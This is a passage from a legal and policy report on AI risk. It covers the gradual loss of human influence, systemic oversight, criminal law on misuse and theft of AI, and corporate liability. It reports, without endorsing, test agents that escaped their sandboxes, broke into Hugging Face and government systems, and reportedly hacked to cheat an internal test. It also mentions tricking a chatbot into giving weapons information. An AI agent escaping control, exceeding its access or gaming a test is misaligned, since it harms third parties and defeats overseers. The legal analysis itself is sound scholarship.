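4. Some institutions already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
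5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would limit the practice.
6. If people lose enough influence in all these areas at once, they can no longer control resources or change the outcome, and may eventually struggle to meet even their basic needs.

No employer in this account has to break the law. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, so each company has a reason to hand a little more decision-making to AI. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society as a whole can drift even when every AI system does exactly what its operator specified.

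The second step has some support from history. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if a state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies. An obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would give people money but leave them dependent on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

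The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the least certain. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed around 60% for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may be able to do the new work too, because it could compete with people at nearly every mental task. If it can't, or if people strongly prefer to deal with other people, the remaining steps are much less convincing.

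Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that works well, because good performance would persuade people to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that organisations will withhold power from AI until it proves reliable therefore does not address this concern.

Rules on uses can slow this process. The EU AI Act requires a human overseer to be assigned, which keeps a person involved in hiring, credit and other listed decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also propose mandatory human oversight, along with taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI ownership of assets. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that imposes one may fall behind those that don't.

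### Small disruptions and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a gradual process, but hers ends with institutions breaking down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that might keep running smoothly while ignoring human interests.

She assumes that many different AI systems cause small, local disruptions. In her account, these disruptions spread because economic, political and military systems are connected. They then amplify each other, and society gradually loses its ability to recover. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

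She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance has become routine, and fake material has destroyed trust in public information. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response.

Automation and much of the data collection in the scenario might be legal, but the cyberattack and the bioterrorism would not be. The risk she describes therefore overlaps with the risks from criminals and hostile states, and part of the remedy would be the same.

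Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the rapid global spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. This example shows that a shock can travel quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, as her conclusion requires.

The other objection is that so many interacting causes are too complex to predict. She considers the complexity an advantage because it draws attention to warning signs and critical thresholds that a simpler theory would leave out. That is a fair reason to collect more data. But she leaves the task of estimating those thresholds to later research, so a regulator cannot yet use her hypothesis to judge how close society is to a collapse.

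### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both arguments underestimate people. In his view, they treat technology as the main force in history and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks they include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. He expects political movements, conflicts between groups, and differences between countries to change the course of events, and perhaps reverse it.

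This is a good objection to any claim that the process is inevitable, because workers, voters and courts often resist a new technology long before it becomes dominant. It is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose model allows for local recoveries and for a period in which corrective feedback still contains the damage. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and organise, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they had any effect.

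Jedlička's objection therefore seems strongest for the early stages, when governments and employers still need people's cooperation. It would weaken if the third step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument came true. He also offers little reassurance, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

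### Laws that look at totals

Financial supervisors already watch for harms that no single firm causes. The Bank of England has principles for how each bank manages the risks of its models, including AI models. Its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* describes a separate programme on how AI affects the financial system as a whole.

Stock markets have a more direct tool, the circuit breaker, which automatically halts trading when prices move too far. It stops everyone, so nobody has to prove that a particular trader did anything wrong. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar pauses for other important systems of AI agents, and perhaps rules that stop too many agents from updating at once.

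These tools regulate trading, which is a use of technology. Application-level rules can therefore address a combined harm if one authority monitors the whole sector and has the power to act on what it finds. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are weak here partly because they were drafted to assign duties product by product.

A supervisor also needs data, and even financial supervisors don't have enough. The Financial Stability Board (2024), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that existing rules address many of the weaknesses AI may create but might not cover all of them. A year later, the board said that authorities were still at an "early stage" of tracking these risks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Correlations between markets and dependence on outside suppliers were particularly hard to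 monitor. An authority that oversees hiring would probably know even less, since employers don't report their decisions the way banks report their finances.

The rules may also need to change for markets where software makes the decisions. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers that they must keep the next technological surprise from becoming a test of financial stability. According to The Next Web, she indicated that monitoring AI may require more sophisticated rules.

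Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include effects on elections and public health, not only harm to individual users. But each company assesses its own service, so the assessments could miss an effect that arises only because several platforms use similar AI.

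Rules on single models may miss these harms too. A developer can test how accurately its model ranks job applicants, but it cannot learn from that test how many employers will rely on the model. The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks that developers should always assess, but shared dependence and the gradual loss of human influence are not among them. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating whole companies, which would give a regulator a broader view of each developer, but not of how different developers' agents interact.

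Kasirzadeh proposes a network of authorities that each monitor one sector and share their data. Hammond and colleagues would add public records of which products depend on which models and datasets, which would at least show where many organisations rely on the same supplier. To monitor the gradual handover of decisions to AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws are becoming. A government could start collecting some of these figures now, but it would not yet know what levels should worry it, because Kulveit and colleagues list the critical thresholds among the open research questions.

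## Does criminal law stop people who misuse or steal AI?

Fraud, hacking and theft usually have a culprit to prosecute, unlike harms that build up from many lawful decisions. Criminal law applies whether or not the culprit's use of AI is on a list of high-risk uses. Perault and other defenders of use-based rules therefore rely heavily on criminal law, and they are largely right that existing offences already forbid the worst conduct. It is much less certain that the threat of prosecution stops people, particularly when the harm could be very large or the offender lives abroad.

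### Offences that need no mention of AI

American federal law covers most of the serious misuse described so far. None of these offences depends on whether the offender used AI.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove, in outline | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (18 U.S.C. 175) | The person knowingly developed, acquired or possessed a germ or toxin for use as a weapon | Life |
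| Chemical weapons (section 229) | The person knowingly made, acquired, possessed or used one | Any number of years, with life or the death penalty if someone dies |
| Computer damage (section 1030) | The person sent code or commands that intentionally damaged a computer without permission | Usually 10 years for a serious first offence |
| Weapons information (section 842(p)) | The person shared it for a violent crime, or with someone known to be planning one | 20 years |
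| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | The person took them for the economic benefit of anyone but the owner (the thief included), knowing or intending that this would injure the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | The person took them, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years |

Most of these laws also punish attempts and conspiracies. The law on biological weapons applies long before an attack, because possessing a germ for use as a weapon is a complete offence in itself.

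Section 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999, is the closest American law comes to a ban on weapons uplift. Suppose a man tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent and sends the answer to a friend who has said he wants to attack a crowd. The man has probably committed the offence, because he knows what his friend intends. A company that publishes an open-weight model able to give the same answer has not committed it, because the company neither wants an attack nor knows of anyone planning one. The requirement of intent or knowledge protects chemistry teachers and textbook publishers, and without it the law would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. But the requirement also means that the section rarely applies to whoever supplied the dangerous ability.

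The general rules on helping a criminal have the same limit. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, aiding and abetting requires a deliberate act to further the crime, done with the purpose of seeing it succeed, while conspiracy requires an agreement to commit it. Knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough. Because generative AI has so many legitimate uses, prosecutors would struggle to show that its developer intended the unlawful ones.

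Suppliers whose business is crime are easier to charge. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged Jacob Butler, a Canadian, with aiding and abetting computer intrusion. They accuse him of running a service that infected over a million devices and sold other criminals access to them for attacks, according to Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet*. The case does not involve AI, but a company that sold a hacking model to criminals could face a similar charge. Anthropic could not face one over the GTG-1002 spies' use of its model, because they deceived it about who they were.

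### AI in the evidence

Prosecutors have started to bring cases in which AI was part of the method. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports that three men allegedly impersonated chief executives and lawyers to get accounting staff to send large wire transfers. No court has yet tested these accusations. If they are true, the deepfakes made the lie more convincing, but lying to obtain money was already fraud.

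In May 2025, a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying him with large quantities of ammonium nitrate, but Park died in custody that June, before trial. The chat records helped investigators reconstruct how the bomber had prepared. They would have had less evidence if he had run an open-weight model on his own computer and wiped the disk.

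### The Linwei Ding case

The leading prosecution for AI theft concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the secrets he took, which covered the chips, networking hardware and software that let Google's data centres train and run large models. He did not take a model's weights. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* says he copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.

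Meanwhile, Ding was talking to a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, while Ding was in China he had an intern use his Google ID card so that he would seem to be at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

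Prosecutors first indicted Ding in March 2024. They eventually charged him with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

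On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge had ruled earlier, PYMNTS reported, that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, but prosecutors still had to prove Ding's intent or knowledge when he stole the files.

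The theft that prosecutors presented to the jury ended in the spring of 2023, but their best evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. They argued that he had planned to do so from the start, and that the download in December was part of the same continuing crime. The judge replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was a separate theft. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, add that a defendant's ineptitude can also undermine proof of intent. The ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

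Ding's seven theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison and Ding asked for home confinement, Atkins (2026) reports in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500.

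Sentences for similar thefts vary widely. The US Department of Justice reports that an engineer who stole missile-detection technology got 46 months, and that one who took chip secrets to a Chinese start-up got eight months (*Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Both pleaded guilty, and the first had stolen military technology, so neither is an exact comparison. But if Ding's sentence is at all typical, someone offered a fortune for a frontier model's weights might consider a year in prison an acceptable risk.

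The government is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The conviction gives Perault some support, because it relied on ordinary trade secret law and needed no new law on AI. Trade secret law would presumably cover weights too, if the developer had kept them secret. It is harder to apply to distillation, since the copier learns from answers that the developer's own service sent out. Ding was also unusually easy to catch, because he lived in California, worked for the victim and used an account in his own name. Even so, more than four years passed between his first upload and his sentence.

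### Offenders abroad

The delay can be much longer when the suspect is in another country. Help Net Security's *Russian man indicted for spreading malware to 80,000 freelancers* (2026) describes a hacking campaign that allegedly ran from 2016 to 2017. Police arrested the suspect in Cyprus in May 2025, and he reached the United States in August 2026. Prosecutors got him only because he was in a country willing to extradite him. China does not extradite its own citizens, so the GTG-1002 operators can probably avoid an American court by staying in China.

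A foreign company may be no easier to convict than a foreign hacker. American prosecutors pursued the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group for economic espionage for 15 years, then permanently dropped the case in July 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. But Walter Liew, who stole the secrets in the United States, received a 15-year sentence in 2014. Sidley says the criminal courts are often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result. The American government has begun to sanction foreign beneficiaries of such thefts, including Ding's company. These sanctions are among the national security measures covered later.

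### How British law differs

English law is stricter than US law with people who help criminals. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit it and that the act will help. The person need not want the crime to happen, but has a defence if they acted reasonably. An AI company that kept serving a customer after its staff had concluded he was a hacker would be at more legal risk in England than in the United States. Knowing only that some unidentified customer will misuse a model probably isn't enough for liability in either country.

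Britain gives trade secrets less protection. English courts have not treated information as property that can be stolen since a 1979 case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance. The National Security Act 2023 made taking trade secrets an offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison, but only where there is a link to a foreign power. Prosecutors can prove the link by showing that the defendant intended to benefit that power, or acted on its behalf and ought reasonably to have known that he was doing so.

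If Ding had worked in London and prosecutors had lost the argument about China, they would also have lost their main trade secret charge. They would have needed a different charge, such as fraud by abuse of a position of trust. The gap comes from how the British law is drafted, and Parliament could close it by copying the American theft offence.

### Why a fine does little to deter a catastrophe

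A thief or attacker may cause far more harm than he has the money to pay for. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, accounted for this problem in a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, which compared making people pay for harm afterwards with setting safety requirements in advance. He argued that the choice depends on four conditions.

- Information. If the people running an activity know its risks better than a regulator does, liability has the advantage, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
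- Ability to pay. Someone who can't pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it, which favours regulation.
- Chance of escaping suit. Victims may not discover who harmed them, or may discover it too late, which also favours regulation.
- Administrative cost. Courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone, including the careful. This favours liability.

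Shavell concluded that the best policy often combines liability and regulation. He was writing about accidents and damages, so applying his conditions to deliberate crime stretches them a little. The information condition changes most, because an attacker understands his own plan but has no wish to make it safer. The cost condition still favours criminal law, because almost everyone who uses a chatbot is harmless and inspecting them all would be very expensive.

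The other two conditions can be combined in a short calculation. Suppose an attacker with $1 million causes $1 billion of harm and has a 50% chance of being caught. If the court takes everything he has, his expected payment is

0.5 × $1 million = $500,000,

or 0.05% of the harm. To make him bear the full expected cost, the court would have to collect $2 billion whenever it caught him. Better policing hardly helps here. If the police caught every such attacker, the expected payment would only double, to 0.1%.

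The same calculation is much less worrying for small crimes. A fraudster who steals $5,000 can usually repay it, and he has to keep stealing to make a living, which gives the police several chances to catch him. Perault's argument works well for that kind of crime. A company worth tens of billions of dollars could also pay for the $1 billion harm, which is one reason to place some duties on developers.

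### What prison and the law of attempt add

Prison deters even people without money. If an offender has a 50% chance of being caught, a 20-year sentence amounts to an expected ten years in prison, which would deter most people. Shavell made a similar argument in 1985 to explain why societies imprison offenders who could not pay a large enough fine. Prison also keeps offenders away from new victims during their sentence.

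The threat of punishment depends heavily on the chance of being caught. If a hacker protected by his own government has only a 1% chance of being caught, the same 20-year sentence amounts to an expected ten weeks in prison. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of the research that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Punishment also has an upper limit, so an attacker who already faces life in prison for killing one person has no further legal reason to stop before killing a thousand. Some attackers, like the Palm Springs bomber, do not live to be sentenced.

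The law of attempt matters more for catastrophic harm because it lets the police act before anyone is hurt. Under federal law, an attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it. Asking a chatbot how to grow a virus would rarely be enough, since students do that too. Someone who wrote down a plan to infect a city and then ordered equipment under a false name would very probably meet the test. A comparison limited to fines and damages leaves out this power to intervene early, so it underrates criminal law.

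Someone still has to notice the preparations, most likely an AI company that monitors its users, a DNA supplier that screens its orders, or a friend who calls the police. The offences in the table do not generally require AI companies to monitor users or suppliers to screen orders. Much of the protection that defenders credit to existing offences therefore depends on safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily or that other laws require. A group running an open-weight model on its own servers avoids monitoring by an AI company.

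### Offences aimed at the tool

A legislature can ban tools made for crime, without waiting for someone to commit or attempt the crime. The British government proposed this for AI in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program made or adapted to create sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. Parliament can amend a bill before passing it, and new offences often take effect months later, so these terms don't establish what police can charge today.

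Under this design, the police would not have to find an image or a victim. A man who retrained an ordinary image generator for the purpose would commit the offence even if he had not yet used it. The words "made or adapted" exclude the general model he started from, so its developer would not be criminally liable for what he did. The offence would cover people who build and trade such tools, though a file that someone keeps on his own computer and never shares would be hard to detect.

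The ban is easy to justify because no member of the public has a lawful use for such a program. Hacking tools are different, and Britain's experience with them suggests how difficult a wider ban would be. A 2006 amendment to the Computer Misuse Act made it a crime to supply a program or data believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. Model weights are data, so on a literal reading a developer could commit this offence by publishing a capable model that it expected criminals to use. Official guidance reduces this risk by directing prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether a tool has wide legitimate use, as general models plainly do. The offence therefore seems most useful against someone who removes a model's safeguards and advertises it to criminals, although the maximum sentence is only two years.

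Bans of this kind can also obstruct safety work. Creating sexual images of children was already illegal in Britain, so developers could not lawfully check whether their models would produce them. In November 2025 the government proposed an exception for approved developers and child-protection organisations. A ban on hacking models would need a similar exception for the tests that AISI and the developers run without safeguards.

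## Can a company be prosecuted for what its AI did unasked?

Hacking laws punish people who meant to break in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to break into another organisation in 2026. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, who said the reports on the Hugging Face breach would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout. But that replacement adds a person who intended the crime, which is the one thing a prosecutor lacks.

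Most serious crimes require a forbidden act and a mental state, or mens rea. People act intentionally if they mean to do something, and knowingly if they are aware they are doing it. They are reckless if they see a serious, unjustified risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. OpenAI's conduct before the breach looks negligent and perhaps reckless, but the main American hacking law generally requires knowledge or intent.

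### The hacking law, provision by provision

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, contains four offences that might apply to an AI agent's break-in.

| Provision | What the person must do | Mental state about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | No damage required | 1 year, or 5 in cases such as hacking for profit |
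| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intent | 10 years if the harm is serious |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years if the harm is serious |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None, but both damage and financial loss must result | 1 year |

OpenAI's agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face, so the part of (a)(2) that requires obtaining information is easy to prove. Intentional access is harder. Under Justice Department policy, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to attack practice targets inside a sandbox. After the breach, the company also asked Hugging Face about the intruder, which suggests it did not yet know that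 the agents were its own.

The offence in (a)(5)(A) does not mention access, so a prosecutor could avoid arguing about who entered the computer. Staff knowingly launched agents that would send commands. However, the offence also requires intent to cause the damage, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted any. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Taking over a server may qualify, but copying files from it may not.

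Under (a)(5)(C), the intruder must have meant to get in, but his state of mind about the damage does not matter. A man who enters a hospital's network out of curiosity and accidentally crashes it is guilty, even if he was careful.

### Does the recklessness offence fit?

A law firm writing on Mondaq (2026) considers (a)(5)(B) more promising, and says it has a "built-in recklessness standard". The firm suggests that a company might be reckless if it tells a very capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves some connection to the internet. That fairly describes what OpenAI did, and OpenAI also let a test continue after the alarm in June.

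The argument fails because of the wording that the analysis itself quotes. The offence covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. The damage need only be reckless, but the access must be intentional. A hacker who deliberately enters a bank's network and carelessly wipes a database is therefore guilty, while a company that carelessly releases an agent that does so is not, unless someone there meant the agent to enter the network.

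The analysis relies on two cases, but in both the defendant intended the access, whereas at OpenAI nobody seems to have intended it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. He had written it to get into other people's machines, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not wanted the damage. The other case is a lawsuit against Porsche over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a car's systems. Porsche meant to send the update to the car but did not want to damage it.

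Prosecutors might try to prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which another legal analysis on Mondaq discusses. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, a person who believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. This argument might work if a manager had seen signs that agents were inside another company's network and told staff not to look. But OpenAI's staff seem to have misunderstood the warnings they had, which is not deliberate avoidance. Even if prosecutors proved knowledge, that might not be enough for an offence that requires intentional access.

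Lawyers who know the field mostly doubt that charges would succeed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he defines as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Most criminal lawyers would call that knowledge, so his version of recklessness is unusually hard to prove. An ordinary definition would make it easier for prosecutors to show that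 OpenAI was reckless, but it would not satisfy the Act's requirement that a defendant "intentionally accesses" a computer.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is less doubtful. He says in the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that it might choose to make an example of one. He does not explain in the article how a prosecutor would prove intentional access.

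### What the Ninth Circuit decided

No criminal court has ruled on a break-in by an autonomous agent, but a federal appeals court ruled in a related civil case in August 2026. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop for its user. The agent sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its online shop, and sued in November 2025 under (a)(2) and a similar California law. A district court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, overturned it on 4 August.

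Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies. He reasoned that the agent, however advanced, is a tool and not a person. The customer accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices.

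Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling may give AI developers some protection. But the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and sent the case back. They did not decide whether Perplexity had permission to use the site, or whether it might owe damages under other laws for its agent's conduct. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they also left open whether a developer could control its agent closely enough to be the one gaining access. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says he expects courts to examine what each provider does for its users. He warns that a provider could become responsible by crossing an "undefined and currently invisible line".

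The ruling would help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, whose customers sent the agent to Amazon from their own computers. In July OpenAI launched the agents itself and ran them on its own systems, with no customer involved. If the agents were tools, only OpenAI's staff were using them. A court could therefore decide that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers and still acquit it, because nobody at the company had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Mike Masnick makes a similar point in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), writing that a person does the accessing and it is hard to work out which one.

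The California law in the case is slightly broader, because it also covers a person who causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". That is a fairly good description of a company that launches an agent. But the person must act knowingly, so the prosecutor would again have to show what somebody at the company knew.

### Whose guilt counts as the company's?

A company has no mind, so the law needs a rule for whose state of mind to attribute to it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have different rules.

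American federal law has one of the broadest rules on corporate crime. Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway, a company has been guilty of a crime that an employee, even a junior one, commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes in The Straits Times that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, "at least for now". Under the federal criminal rule, though, a human employee who hacked another company to cheat on an internal test might not count as acting for the employer's benefit.

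An AI agent isn't an employee, and the Ninth Circuit has called one a tool. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find a guilty mind in anything other than a human. Prosecutors would therefore have to find an employee with the necessary intent. Some American courts have let juries combine what different employees knew. At OpenAI, one team noticed the message board in May and other staff handled the June alarm, so together they may have known more than any one employee did. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' intentions, and in this case no employee seems to have had even part of the necessary intent.

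English law traditionally allowed a company to be convicted only if someone at its very top was guilty. A 2023 Act extended this to senior managers acting within their authority, but only for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes, and its list of these did not include hacking. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, would extend the rule to every offence.

Suppose a developer in London ran the same test as OpenAI and the rule in that bill applied. Prosecutors would have to show that a senior manager, such as the head of research, committed the hacking offence. Under the Computer Misuse Act, recklessness about damage can be enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. A head of research who thought the agents were still in their sandbox would not know they were doing anything unauthorised. The on-call engineer's knowledge would not count as hers, so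 the British rule seems even less likely to lead to a conviction than the American one.

Australia's Criminal Code comes closest to judging the organisation itself. A company has the required mental state if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this by showing a "corporate culture" that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices in the relevant part of the company, so prosecutors don't have to identify a guilty manager.

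This rule could matter for the agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's research division tolerated agents that broke out of their limits, because a team there had noticed some forbidden access by 26 May and testing continued. OpenAI was also slow to tell the agency, but that would be weaker evidence because it came after the offence.

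The defence would have good replies. OpenAI did isolate its tests, and it fixed flaws when it understood them. The Code also requires an employee, agent or officer to carry out the criminal act, and "agent" means someone with legal authority to act for the company, which software presumably does not have. So the prosecutor would have to argue that the staff who started the task caused the access themselves. The main Australian offence of accessing restricted data requires intent to cause the access and knowledge that it is unauthorised. Evidence of a lax culture could support an accusation that the company tolerated break-ins, but it would be much weaker evidence that the company intended this one.

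### When does the next breach become foreseeable?

Each incident makes it harder for a developer to claim that it could not have expected the next one. Calo says OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it over the Hugging Face breach, but companies with later breaches can't. According to the Los Angeles Times, besides OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta has said that one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company, and Google has made a similar disclosure.

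Whether a breach was foreseeable depends on what the company knew when it ran the test, so the order of events matters. Anthropic's models had already entered the three organisations when the company started looking for such incidents, and the Medicare breach came a month before OpenAI discovered its role at Hugging Face. The later publicity did not make those breaches more foreseeable, though OpenAI did have its own warnings from May onwards. The breach of a New South Wales government system, shortly before the Australian hearing in October, is harder to excuse because it followed months of publicity.

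Foreseeability matters most in a negligence lawsuit, where the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Calo and Tokson think civil cases are more promising than criminal ones. California has passed a law that stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Some lawyers would go further and make developers pay even when they were careful, which a later section covers.

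Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks repeated incidents could also help prosecutors in criminal cases. In his view, only the first company could say that it didn't know its agents might break out. That goes too far if it means every later breach is knowing, because a developer may know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that they will do so in a particular test.

The number of tests complicates this. Suppose a company knew that its agents broke into a real organisation about once in every 47,000 runs, as Anthropic's did, and launched another 141,000 runs without changing anything. It should expect about three more break-ins, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is

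1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^141,000 ≈ 95%.

If the company kept running its cyber tests, it would be nearly certain that a break-in would happen, though it could not say in which run or to whom. (Anthropic stopped its tests.) Courts would probably hesitate to treat this as intent. A firm that builds enough bridges can be just as sure that someone will get hurt, and prosecutors do not charge it with assault. But if a law made it a crime to be reckless about the break-in itself, near-certainty would be strong evidence of that recklessness.

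### Has anyone opened a case?

By late September 2026, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the breaches, according to the Los Angeles Times. It could have been investigating confidentially, and Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. In early October, Johnson was still discussing charges as hypothetical. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened a congressional investigation, but Congress can't bring criminal charges.

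Kash Patel, the FBI's director, called autonomous attacks "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September. He said the bureau needed to go after people who create models to commit crimes, but should not punish someone who lawfully made something that a criminal then took and changed. The second situation resembles the misuse of an open-weight model. The July breaches were different, because no outside criminal was involved and the developers were running their own models. If the FBI investigates only models built for crime, it will not investigate those breaches.

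Other officials have been more open to prosecution. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. In June, before the breaches became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order can't change what counts as illegal, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

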